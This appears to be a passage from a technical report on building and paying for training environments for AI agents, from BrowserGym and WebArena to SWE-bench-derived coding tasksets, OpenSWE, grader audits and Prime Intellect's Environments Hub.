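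BrowserGym connects agents to many web environments. *WorkArena* (2024) introduced it as a Gym environment built around the Chromium browser, so the agent uses Gym's `reset` and `step`. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) made existing web tests available through this interface and compared models on six of them. A developer can write one agent for all these tests but still has to host sites such as WebArena's.

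### Two training projects

Yan, Jiao and colleagues trained on a single computer that a small laboratory might own, with eight accelerator chips of 72 gigabytes each, 192 processor cores and 1.5 terabytes of memory. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and used the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B as the teacher. They first trained the small model to imitate 5,000 successful trajectories from the teacher, then trained it by RL on 1,600 tasks, with eight attempts at each.

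Wang and colleagues worked with the larger models Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion and uses about 17 billion. They collected 3,578 successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for imitation and ran RL on 10,858 of their tasks.

| Starting model | Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
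|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | OSWorld | 15.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | WebArena, three sites | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebArena, not used in training | 40.8 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | WebArena, not used in training | 54.0 | 56.0 |

In the small run, imitation raised the OSWorld score from 15.0 to 21.6 per cent, and RL then raised it to 25.5. On WebArena, imitation added 1.6 points and RL added another 3.1. Sagtani and Garg had found almost no gain from RL, but their model had already learned most of its task from perfect demonstrations, whereas this agent still failed nine WebArena tasks in ten after imitation. This low success rate also made RL inefficient. If every task had a success rate of 10 per cent, all eight attempts would fail in about 43 per cent of groups, and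 the share would be higher if some tasks were much harder than others.

After training, the larger project's 35-billion-parameter model matched the score of the untrained 397-billion-parameter model. This helps developers whose chips can't hold the larger model, but those who can run it get the same score without any training. Because the project began with imitation of Claude, some of the gain may come from that imitation rather than from RL.

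The WebArena rows show how Wang and colleagues' models did on software they had not practised on. The smaller model gained 3.7 points and the larger 2.0, compared with 7.6 and 10.4 on OSWorld-Verified, where the tasks were new but the kinds of program were familiar. Some of what the agents learned thus seems to carry over to new websites. The evidence is weak for the larger model, because its gain is close to the sampling error, which is about 1.8 points for a score near 50 per cent on 812 tasks.

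The variety of environments seems to matter as well as the number of trajectories. When Wang and colleagues increased the pool from 10 environments to 80, the agents improved in ways that extra trajectories alone did not match. This is a reason to share environments, since a small developer would struggle to build 80 alone. Training also taught the agents to combine several actions in one step. This shortened their trajectories by 33 to 45 per cent without lowering their scores, so later rollouts need less compute.

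### What a small developer still pays for

Yan, Jiao and colleagues needed 128 environments at once to make eight attempts at each of the 16 tasks in a batch. In ordinary Docker containers, each copy of a WebArena site took about 2.1 gigabytes of memory and 6.8 gigabytes of disk space, and each OSWorld desktop took about 2.7 gigabytes of memory. Running 128 OSWorld desktops would take about 340 gigabytes of memory, which would require a large server rather than a desktop computer.

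The CUA-Sandbox system reduces memory use and startup time by running shared programs once and storing separately only the data that each agent changes. Memory fell to about 0.5 gigabytes per WebArena copy and 0.8 per desktop. Preparing eight WebArena copies took 26 seconds, compared with 69 using Docker. Real training would speed up by less than these times suggest, because it also includes time spent running the model, which a faster start doesn't shorten. The agents did almost nothing in the Docker test, where preparation took all but 0.4 of the 69 seconds.

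Cheaper environments may also change the scores. Yan, Jiao and colleagues ran four models on three tests in both systems, and all twelve scores were higher in theirs. Most differences were small, but one model's OSWorld score rose from 24.4 to 34.4 per cent. If the systems were equivalent, some scores should have been lower. The scores may be higher because slow or broken software causes fewer failed attempts in their system. The graders count such failures as the agent's.

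OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task, so a group of eight attempts would use over five hours of virtual machine time. Steel lists a commercial agent at $15.70 per task, so eight attempts would cost about $126. A developer who runs a small open model pays less per attempt but may need more attempts before one succeeds.

The agent's observations would count towards a compute cap, unlike the virtual machines, because the model has to process them on accelerators. Xie and colleagues found that even a shortened accessibility tree may need 6,000 tokens per observation, so an agent that kept every observation over 30 steps could accumulate 180,000 tokens. Screenshots also accumulate. Wang and colleagues split each rollout into several training samples, keeping recent screenshots and replacing old ones with short placeholders. This limits the length of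 each sample, but the agent can no longer look back at old screens.

Software licensing limits which environments can be made public. Xie and colleagues built their main set of tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and free programs such as LibreOffice. Windows needs a paid licence, and they judged that installing macOS on computers not made by Apple would be illegal. They cite 2023 figures showing that Linux ran on 3.1 per cent of desktop computers and Windows on 69.5 per cent. They also offer 43 Windows tasks, but users must activate their own copy of Windows.

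Researchers who copy websites can license the code they wrote, but not another company's design, brand or content. AI Alliance's registry page for *WebArena Verified* lists permissive licences for the software and adds a notice that it clones six web platforms. Wang and colleagues' imitation applications copy no company's code, but a language model designed them from screenshots of the real products. A developer who wants to redistribute them, or sell an agent trained on them, would have to settle the rights to design, brand and content separately.

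## From SWE-bench to OpenSWE: code repositories as training environments

Open-source software projects publish most of what a coding task needs, including users' bug reports and the tests that maintainers write along with repairs. Researchers can therefore collect tasks and graders from code repositories instead of inventing them, as they must when they copy a website. The hard part is getting old code to run again. Since 2023, researchers have increased the number of public coding tasks from about 2,300 to well over 100,000, mainly by automating that step.

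### From a merged repair to a task

On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, users report problems as *issues* and developers propose changes as *pull requests*. Maintainers *merge* the changes they accept. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into a test for language models, and most later collections build on its method.

In the calendar example, a script separates the pull request's repair from its tests by file path. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path become the *test patch*, and the remaining changes become the reference solution. The agent receives the issue text and the repository at the commit (saved version) from which the pull request started, but not the test patch or the reference solution. Jimenez and colleagues also leave out comments written after work on the repair began, because they may reveal the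 answer.

An early release of the calendar library may need old versions of Python and of the packages it depends on, so Jimenez and colleagues set up an environment by hand for each release of each project. Their software adds the test patch and runs the tests, then applies the reference solution and runs them again. A successful attempt must pass the tests that failed the first time and passed the second, such as one that adds a month to 31 January, and must not break those that passed both times, such as one that adds a month to 15 March.

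A pull request can become a task only if at least one test fails before the change and passes after it. Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks whose tests call a function that the repair introduced, because an agent can't guess the name the maintainer chose. In the median task, the repository has about 400,000 lines of code and the reference solution changes about 15 lines. Its grader has one test that must start passing and 51 that must keep passing.

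Few pull requests qualify. Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 from 12 popular Python projects. Of these, 11,407 were merged, resolved an issue and changed test files. After the test runs, 2,294 remained, or about one in 40 of the original set.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks. It read a selection of files and wrote a patch in one go, without being able to run any code. Jimenez and colleagues also collected about 19,000 pull requests without environments and trained a 13-billion-parameter model to imitate the human repairs. The training data contained the finished repairs but not the searching and testing that led to them, and the model solved 0.70 per cent of the tasks.

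Most later projects report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that people checked for clear instructions and fair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using it to measure frontier models, but it is still useful for comparing training sets.

### Making more tasks with less human work

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues published the first set of real repository tasks with environments meant for training. They had 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 projects, but configured the software for only 11 projects, largely by hand. This took about 200 hours of their own time and 10,000 processor-core hours, and produced 2,438 tasks. Each task has its own *image*, the stored file system from which a container starts, and the images take up 6 terabytes in total.

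Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate 491 successful trajectories. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0 to 20.6 per cent. They stopped at 491 mainly because they could not afford more attempts by the teacher models, so they could not fully use even this small set of tasks.

Most commits have no issue attached, and some have no tests. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to fill these gaps. It generates tests for commits that lack suitable ones, then has a model write the issue text from the code change and the failing tests. Without the tests, the model tends to write a vague description. This method produced 8,135 tasks, of which 4,578 come from projects that do not appear in SWE-bench.

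Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order of the work by setting up each project once, in its current version, and then breaking it in many ways. A language model inserted bugs, rewrote functions from their descriptions or undid old pull requests. A simple program made mechanical changes. In the calendar library, for example, it might change "less than" to "greater than" where the code checks the length of a month. The software then ran the project's tests and kept every change that made at least one passing test fail.

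This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects and took about 20 hours of one person's time and $1,360, or less than three cents per task. The $1,360 included issue texts for only 10,000 tasks. Adding them for the remaining tasks, at 2.5 cents each, would bring the total up by about $1,000. Tasks from the same project share an image, so the set needs only 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that a separate image for every task would have required 50 to 150 terabytes.

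Collecting the trajectories probably cost much more than creating the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts, each with a $2 spending limit, for a total of at most about $36,000. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 40.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after being trained to imitate 5,016 of the successful attempts.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) returned to real pull requests and automated their collection so that new tasks could be added continually. Fresh tasks are especially useful for evaluation, because a model's pre-training data may include older repairs. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) described Scale-SWE, another large set of mined tasks. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) presented OpenSWE, which covers more projects than any of the others.

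| Set | Published | How the tasks were made | Tasks | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | Merged pull requests, for evaluation | 2,294 | 12 |
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | Merged pull requests | 2,438 | 11 |
| R2E-Gym, training subset | April 2025 | Commits, with generated issue texts | 4,578 | 10 |
| SWE-smith | April 2025 | Bugs inserted into working code | 50,137 | 128 |
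| SWE-rebench | May 2025 | Continuous mining of pull requests | 21,300 | 3,500 |
| Scale-SWE, public part | February 2026 | Automated mining of pull requests | 20,200 | 1,200 |
| OpenSWE | March 2026 | Pull requests, with environments built by agents | 45,320 | 12,800 |

The number of tasks alone is a poor guide to how useful a set is for training. Artificial issue texts seem to work about as well as real ones. Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 trajectories from tasks with real issues and another on 400 from tasks with generated issues and tests, and the models scored 28.0 and 27.8 per cent respectively. Artificial bugs seem less useful than real ones. Using the same training procedure for both sets, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* found SWE-smith slightly worse than SWE-Gym, although SWE-smith has 20 times as many tasks.

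The kind of artificial bug also seems to matter. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on trajectories from one kind of bug at a time. The model scored 9.2 per cent when trained with bugs made by undoing pull requests, and 5.7 per cent with bugs that a language model was asked to insert. Bugs made by rewriting functions or by mechanical changes gave nearly the same results as undone pull requests, at 8.8 and 8.6 per cent, and cost less to make.

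### How OpenSWE's agents build an environment

Fu and colleagues began with about 572,000 pull requests from Python projects. Each pull request had a linked issue and changed some code outside the tests. They gave the set-up work to four agents, with the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 as the construction model.

An exploration agent reads files such as the installation guide and the list of dependencies, and reports which versions and test commands the project uses. A second agent uses that report to write a Dockerfile, the instructions for building a container. For the calendar library, the Dockerfile might specify Python 3.8, copy in the unrepaired code and install the packages it needs. A third agent writes the grading script, which applies the patch, runs the tests related to the issue and prints a code for success or failure. This agent may also write new tests if the pull request's own tests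 miss part of the issue.

Ordinary software then builds the container and runs the reference-solution check, and an analysis agent reads the logs. If the check failed, this agent works out whether the Dockerfile or the script is at fault and sends specific feedback to the agent responsible. If the check passed, it looks for shortcuts, such as a script with the expected result written into it. The cycle repeats until the environment works or the analysis agent judges the problem unsolvable, for example because two dependencies conflict.

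Much of the engineering reduces repeated work. The researchers prepared base images for Python 2.7 and for every version from 3.5 to 3.14, and kept local copies of the repositories so that a network failure would not ruin a build. When only the grading script changed between rounds, the software reused the container image, which made that round about five times as fast. On 64 machines with 32 processor cores each, construction took about two weeks and produced 45,320 working environments, or 8 per cent of the candidates.

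The pipeline's scripts run only selected tests to save time, so a repair that breaks some distant part of the project may pass. The reference-solution check doesn't detect this weakness, because the maintainers' own repair breaks nothing. SWE-bench's method has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

### Twenty dollars to build, 163 to keep

Construction cost $891,000, and Fu and colleagues spent another $576,000 on sampling trajectories and selecting tasks. About 9,000 environments remained after selection:

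- cost per environment built: $891,000 ÷ 45,320 ≈ $20
- cost per environment retained: ($891,000 + $576,000) ÷ 9,000 ≈ $163

Most of the construction budget probably went to the language model. If the whole budget had gone on the 64 machines, each would have cost about $41 an hour, far more than a 32-core server normally rents for. Automating the set-up work replaced human labour mostly with inference.

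To select tasks, the researchers had the open-weight model GLM-4.7 attempt each one four times, and kept the successful trajectories from tasks that it solved once or twice. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that a task passes this filter is:

4p(1 − p)³ + 6p²(1 − p)²

The filter is meant to remove tasks that are trivial or unsolvable. A task that GLM-4.7 solves 40 per cent of the time has a 69 per cent chance of passing the filter, while one that it solves 90 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance. In one trivial task, the issue names the file and the exact text to change. In another task, the grader doesn't match the issue, which requires checking a full commit identifier, although its first seven characters are enough to pass the test.

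Many of the other 36,000 environments may have been too easy for GLM-4.7, and a weaker model could still learn from them through RL. The $163 figure therefore reflects one teacher model and one selection rule. A developer with a different starting model would need to select environments again, at least for RL.

Fu and colleagues published the environments, the grading scripts and the construction software. Later users don't have to spend the $891,000 or run the 64 machines, but they still have to store the images, run the containers and pay for the model's attempts. If each task took one to three gigabytes, as in SWE-bench, 45,320 separate images would take up roughly 45 to 136 terabytes, although OpenSWE's shared base images should reduce this.

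Running attempts at a task soon costs more than building its environment. Four attempts at each of 45,320 tasks make about 181,000 attempts, so each attempt accounted for at most about $3.20 of the $576,000. At that price, building an environment costs as much as about six attempts at its task, so a single GRPO group of eight attempts costs more. Eight attempts at each of the 9,000 retained tasks would cost up to $230,000. A 32-billion-parameter model is cheaper to run than GLM-4.7, but the developer has to pay for new attempts in every training run, while the environment only has to be built once.

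### What imitation on OpenSWE achieved

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B on about 13,000 successful trajectories, using SFT alone with GLM-4.7 as the teacher. With SWE-agent, an open-source harness for repairing code, the 32B model solved 62.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and the 72B model solved 66.0 per cent. With another harness, OpenHands, they solved 59.8 and 65.0 per cent. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a close relative of the smaller model, had scored 7.0 per cent before training in Pan and colleagues' experiments, so imitation probably accounts for most of the result.

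To compare sources of tasks, Fu and colleagues also trained the same models on trajectories from SWE-rebench. Before they could do so, they had to drop about 2,500 of its 21,300 tasks, because the reference solution no longer ran on their machines. The scores below are percentages on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model and harness | Trained on SWE-rebench | Trained on OpenSWE | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
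| 32B, SWE-agent | 50.2 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
| 72B, SWE-agent | 63.4 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| 32B, OpenHands | 51.4 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| 72B, OpenHands | 62.4 | 65.0 | 65.5 |

The 32-billion-parameter model scored 12.2 points higher with one harness and 8.4 points higher with the other when trained on OpenSWE instead of SWE-rebench. For the larger model, the advantage was only 2.6 points with either harness, not much more than the sampling error of about two points for a test of 500 tasks. Fu and colleagues credit the quality and diversity of their environments. But OpenSWE is also more than twice as large as the usable part of SWE-rebench, so some of the advantage may come from quantity.

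They also report *log-linear scaling*, which means that the score rises by a roughly constant amount each time training doubles:

score ≈ a + b × log(training steps)

The fit is close for both models and both harnesses, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97, and scores were still rising when training stopped. Fu and colleagues conclude that more environments would bring further gains. The evidence for this is indirect, because the formula uses the number of training steps, not the number of environments. Training went through 13,000 trajectories five times in batches of 128, which takes about 500 steps, roughly where the curves end. Part of the rise therefore comes from repeated training on the same trajectories. Even if the trend holds for new environments, each further gain of the same size would need twice as much training as the one before.

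The models also improved outside programming. The larger one's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 60.4 to 72.6 per cent. Fu and colleagues attribute this to planning skills learned from debugging. However, they compared the trained models with base models without post-training, so imitating a capable model on other kinds of task might have helped as much.

Better starting models have since caught up with much of this work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model with less than a third of the smaller model's parameters, solved 57.2 per cent of 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified before any further training. A developer who downloads that model gets within about five points of what a $1.47 million project achieved with a larger model from 2024, though the comparison is rough because the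 test set-ups differ. Starting from a newer model has also helped with further training. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reports that training on Scale-SWE raised the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, from 22.0 to 64.0 per cent.

### Correct repairs that fail the tests

All these projects use some form of the reference-solution check, but it doesn't show whether correct repairs other than the maintainers' would pass. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an audit of SWE-Gym that looked for correct repairs that the tests reject. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined each condition that the failing tests impose and flagged those that might reject a correct solution. The models' coding agents then wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference solution on the flagged detail, and ran the tests on it. A task counted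 as faulty only if the tests rejected a reasonable patch.

By this standard, 55 per cent of the 2,001 tasks they judged were faulty. About half of the faulty tasks tested behaviour that was not requested in the issue. Another common fault was a test that required exact wording. One task was to make the data library pandas warn users that a feature would be removed. The issue did not specify the wording, but the test required the maintainers' own sentence. All eight attempts in one GRPO group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced that sentence, and four others failed only because they had worded it differently, so training rewarded guessing or remembering the sentence.

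Faulty tests were most common among the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found them in 74 per cent of the tasks that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. If a model always fails a task, a developer therefore can't assume that the task is too difficult.

The obvious remedy is to drop tasks that the model never solves. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set. A run took 80 steps with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 10,240 rollouts. They then measured the share of tasks solved in two benchmarks whose projects did not appear in training:

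| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original SWE-Gym tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original ones, while the simpler filter brought no gain on average. The filter probably didn't help because, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a task that every attempt fails, so such a faulty task wastes rollouts but doesn't reinforce bad habits. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves do affect training, and the filter left them in place. They supplied about a fifth of the groups the model learned from in the original set. Fu and colleagues' rule of keeping tasks solved once or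 twice in four attempts would also keep many of them, although in SFT the model at least imitates only attempts that passed.

Longer training made the difference larger. On a separate set of 100 test tasks, the models trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5 per cent after 30 steps and fell to 48.0 by step 80, while those trained on the audited tasks finished at 53.0. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain, because the experiment used one small model and three runs per training set. But averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on the audited tasks gained more than every run on the original tasks.

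Wrong repairs can also pass the tests. Zhang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong, and confirmed each error by running a counterexample. They added tests that caught about a quarter of these errors, but the trained models' scores barely changed. This doesn't show that wrong passes are harmless, because the same kinds of error may also pass the benchmarks, and the new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks.

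Zhang and colleagues released 1,087 audited tasks, fewer than half of the original set. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task eight times, solving 379 every time and 138 never. The other 570, which it solved only sometimes, would give it a clear signal at the start of training. A full audit may not always be necessary, since the first ratings by Claude and GPT, made without running any code, matched the final verdict on 91 and 95 per cent of tasks respectively. Nobody has tested whether training on tasks selected by these ratings alone works as well.

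### Training without containers

The more tasks a set has, the more container images a developer has to store and start. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses one image for all tasks from the same project and three-month period, because a project's dependencies change more slowly than its code. The team ran 102,582 candidate changes in 30 hours and kept 2,308 tasks, which take up 639 gigabytes. SWE-Gym needs over nine times as much space for a similar number of tasks.

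*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use containers. It gives each attempt a private directory and uses two Linux features to make that directory look like the whole file system, so the agent can't reach files elsewhere. Most Python projects need only a particular version of Python and a set of packages, which take up about 100 megabytes. The software compresses and stores these, then unpacks them for each attempt.

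For SWE-smith, this reduced storage from 295 to 13.5 gigabytes. These figures somewhat overstate the saving, because Yuan and colleagues kept only the roughly 20,000 tasks that worked with the default installation. If the 13.5 gigabytes cover only those tasks, each still takes about a ninth of the space it did before.

They then trained three small models by RL with and without containers, using eight B200 chips and 128 simultaneous attempts. Without containers, preparing an environment took about 24 seconds instead of 89, and whole rollouts took 15 to 29 per cent less time. The models learned about equally well either way. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.8 to 12.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with containers, and from 7.0 to 11.8 per cent without them.

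With 256 simultaneous attempts on one machine, the method was slower than using containers. Rollouts took 551 seconds instead of 431 because unpacking so many environments overloaded the machine. Splitting the work across two machines made the method faster than containers again. Yuan and colleagues also warn that it isolates code less strongly than containers do and is less suitable for untrusted code. This matters for RL because the model runs many commands that nobody has reviewed.

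*SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) goes further and avoids running the project's code. Its agent reads and edits real files, but when it runs a program, a language model predicts the output. At the end, another model predicts the test results and gives the reward. With this system, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.2 to 52.0 per cent after SFT and to 55.0 per cent after RL. It reached 68.2 per cent when the reward model chose the best of eight attempts at each task.

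SWE-World could allow training on projects that are now excluded because their old versions no longer run. But it still depends on containers indirectly, because Sun and colleagues trained its prediction models on records of real runs. These models also need each task's reference solution, which the system hides from the agent. SWE-World is unattractive for a developer short of accelerator chips, because it replaces test runs that need only ordinary processors with more language-model inference.

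## Prime Intellect's Environments Hub: a registry and 365,000 tasks

A developer who wants to train one agent on SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and OpenSWE has to learn three ways of storing containers, running tests and reading the results. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that rents out chips and trains open models, has tried to remove this obstacle, much as Gym removed a similar one for games and simulated robots in 2016. It opened a public registry, the Environments Hub, on 27 August 2025, and in July 2026 it made 23 existing tasksets, with about 365,000 tasks in total, available through one interface.

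### Free environments from a seller of compute

In its launch announcement, *Environments Hub* (2025), Prime Intellect objected to start-ups that build environments and sell them only to a few large closed laboratories. The company argued that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed. It invited anyone to upload environments, offered bounties for particular ones and planned to train its own open model, INTELLECT-3, on the contributions.

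The company also wrote that the biggest barrier for builders had shifted from access to models to the infrastructure and cost of training and running them. It offered cheap compute, inference and training to lower that barrier. Free environments increase demand for these services, because every rollout uses chips and sandboxes that somebody has to pay for. According to *Modern Post-Training* (Brown, 2026), a talk by the company's applied research lead, 1,000 RL steps on the open-weight model GLM-5 take about three days and cost roughly $50,000 at rental prices.

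The business has grown quickly. The July 2026 funding announcement, Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, reports over 6,000 customers and more than $100 million in annualised revenue. Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026) put the company's valuation at $1 billion. Its investors include the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell, which sell the hardware that training needs. Most of the figures about the environments come from Prime Intellect, which profits when people train on them.

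### A package with tasks, a harness and a grader

Prime Intellect's documentation describes the Hub as a registry of Python packages. Users install each environment like any other Python library, and each one lists the software it needs. Packaging environments separately helps when they need different versions of the same software, as Kulak's 146 libraries did.

Prime Intellect uses "environment" to mean a whole package, which holds a dataset of tasks, a harness and a set of scoring functions. Its *Introducing Lab* (2026) calls the scoring functions a rubric. Developers can use the same package for both evaluation and RL.

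The format comes from verifiers, the company's free Python library. *verifiers v1* illustrates it with a taskset of 100 sums, such as "What is 7 + 7?". The grader is a single line that returns 1 if the model's last reply equals the stored answer and 0 otherwise, so "The answer is 14" scores 0. A coding taskset has the same parts, but each does more. For the calendar bug, a set-up function would prepare the unrepaired repository, and the scoring function would add the hidden tests and run them.

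Once a user has installed a package, one command runs an evaluation:

```
uv run eval scaleswe-v1 --harness.id codex --harness.runtime.type prime
```

This command selects the Scale-SWE tasks, uses OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the harness and runs it in Prime Intellect's rented sandboxes.

A training run needs a short configuration file. The example in Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab* (2026) specifies a starting model with 0.8 billion parameters, an environment in which the model reverses text, and 100 training steps. Each step uses 128 rollouts, eight for each of 16 tasks, so the run uses 12,800 in total. The command `prime train` followed by the file's name starts the run on the company's servers.

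The servers generate the rollouts, score them and train a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of additional weights that leaves the original model unchanged. Each customer has their own adapter, so many can share one copy of a large model, and the company charges by the token instead of by the hour. The service opened to everyone in May 2026 with 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Developers with their own chips can instead run the company's open-source trainer, prime-rl. *Exploring Environments Hub*, a user's walkthrough from Hugging Face, covers each step from choosing an environment to using GRPO to train an open model to sort alphabetically.

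### Taskset, harness and runtime

The first version of verifiers built its own loop into each environment, and users plugged tools into it. Brown explains that this worked for simple tool use, but that command-line coding agents kept requiring new extensions because they come with loops of their own. In July 2026 the company therefore released a preview of a redesign, called v1, that splits an environment into three parts:

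- the taskset: the instructions, data, task-specific tools and scoring
- the harness: the program through which the model works on a task
- the runtime: the place where the harness runs, such as a local container or a rented sandbox

A developer could run the calendar repair task with Codex in a container on a laptop, switch to a simpler harness to see whether the score changes, and then run it in a thousand rented sandboxes. The parts have to be compatible, and the library checks whether a harness supports what a taskset requires.

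Harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code send text to a model provider and receive text back, which is not enough for RL. So the library runs a server that imitates the provider. It passes each request to the model being trained, returns the reply to the harness and records the exchange. A developer can then train a model inside the same harness its users will run, without rewriting the harness.

The server also records the exact tokens the model produced and their probabilities. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a trainer that had only the text might reconstruct the wrong sequence and adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never produced.

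Long rollouts also created a storage problem, because the old version saved the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a rollout of 200 turns required:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens

The new version stores each message once, which takes 200,000 tokens. It also handles harnesses that summarise a long conversation and continue from the summary. The parts of the conversation before and after the summary become separate training samples, so a rollout can be longer than the text a model can read at once.

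### Uploads, downloads and training runs

The company has published growth figures in its launch announcement, in *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025), in its announcements of the hosted training service Lab, and on its home page, *Own Your Intelligence*.

| Date | Environments and contributors | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than 30 contributors in the trial week | None given |
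| October 2025 | More than 400 environments | Training and evaluation of INTELLECT-3 |
| February 2026 | More than 1,000 environments by over 250 people | Over 100,000 downloads and 3,000 RL runs |
| May 2026 | No new count | Over 10,000 training runs by hundreds of users |
| November 2026 | More than 2,500 environments | No new count |

A successful upload is weak evidence of quality. In October 2025, Prime Intellect counted just over 80 reviewed implementations among the 400. It paid $100 to $500 for simple environments and $1,000 to over $5,000 for harder ones. Anyone who rebuilt an established benchmark for a harder bounty had to reproduce its known scores for several models before being paid, which is a much better test of quality.

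Downloads average about 100 per environment, and one user may download the same package many times. The training runs are stronger evidence of use, because each one required compute. But customers also train on environments they write themselves, and the company doesn't say how many runs used public ones.

The best-documented cases involve companies with their own tasks. Ramp, a financial software company, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to find answers in spreadsheets, and Prime Intellect reports that the model was 4 per cent more accurate and 27 per cent faster than Claude Opus 4.6. The automation company Zapier used verifiers to build AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Prime Intellect and Nvidia built another 2,500 workflow tasks and trained one of Nvidia's models on them for about 11 hours with 128 chips. The model's score on the public part of a version of AutomationBench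 rose from 34.0 to 57.7 per cent.

Outsiders reuse the format too. The *AutomationBench* documentation for EvalScope, a separate evaluation program, includes instructions for installing Zapier's 600 public tasks with one exact version of verifiers. In *Prime Intellect*, a review of the company's cloud service, Nanos, Nishball and Patel write that the Hub is "quickly becoming the go-to place" for researchers interested in open RL environments. There is good evidence that people use the library and the hosted service, but much less that they train capable agents on environments uploaded by strangers. The exception is INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect trained itself.

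### Twenty-three tasksets behind one interface

Universities and companies had already published most of the tasks in Prime Intellect's July 2026 release, *Scaling Agentic RL*. Prime Intellect adapted them to verifiers v1.

| Kind of task | Tasksets | Tasks | Largest taskset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 11 | about 198,000 | SWE-smith, 83,519 |
| Terminal | 4 | about 28,600 | TMax, 14,600 |
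| Search | 8 | about 137,600 | PaperSearchQA, 59,907 |

In a terminal task, the agent does a job on the command line. In a search task, it answers a question by finding information, often on the web. The 365,000 "environments" in the release's title are tasks. Most of the search tasks include only a question and a way to score the answer, without an environment, so the harness has to supply the search tool. One exception, BrowseComp-Plus, includes a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so its results don't change when the web does. Many search tasks also use a language model to grade answers, which adds to the cost of inference.

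Prime Intellect kept each taskset's own grading method and standardised the steps around it. It also stores about 135,000 container images next to its sandboxes. A developer who started a thousand rollouts at once from Docker Hub, the usual public source of images, would run into download limits. Storing the images next to the sandboxes removes much of the storage burden of large coding tasksets for developers who rent those sandboxes, but developers who use their own machines still have to download and keep the images.

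The total of 365,000 also includes tasks that Prime Intellect's checks rejected. For example, it counts all 32,079 tasks of SWE-rebench V2, although the version that users get by default has 6,275. Using the checked versions of SWE-rebench V2, Multi-SWE and R2E-Gym would lower the total by about 28,000, to roughly 336,000. A few thousand more tasks belong to benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which developers need to keep for testing.

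### Half the checked tasks failed

Before training on a task, a developer needs to know that its grader accepts the known solution and rejects untouched code. Prime Intellect therefore ran the reference-solution check on several coding tasksets. For the calendar bug, the software would apply the maintainers' repair in a fresh sandbox and check that the tests pass. In another, it would leave the code unchanged and check that they fail. Anyone can repeat the check with the command `uv run validate`, which uses no language model and so needs no accelerator chips.

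The company repeated the checks because some tests are *flaky*, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Suppose all four attempts in a GRPO group repair the calendar correctly, but a network delay makes one fail its tests. That attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, so the model learns to avoid a correct repair.

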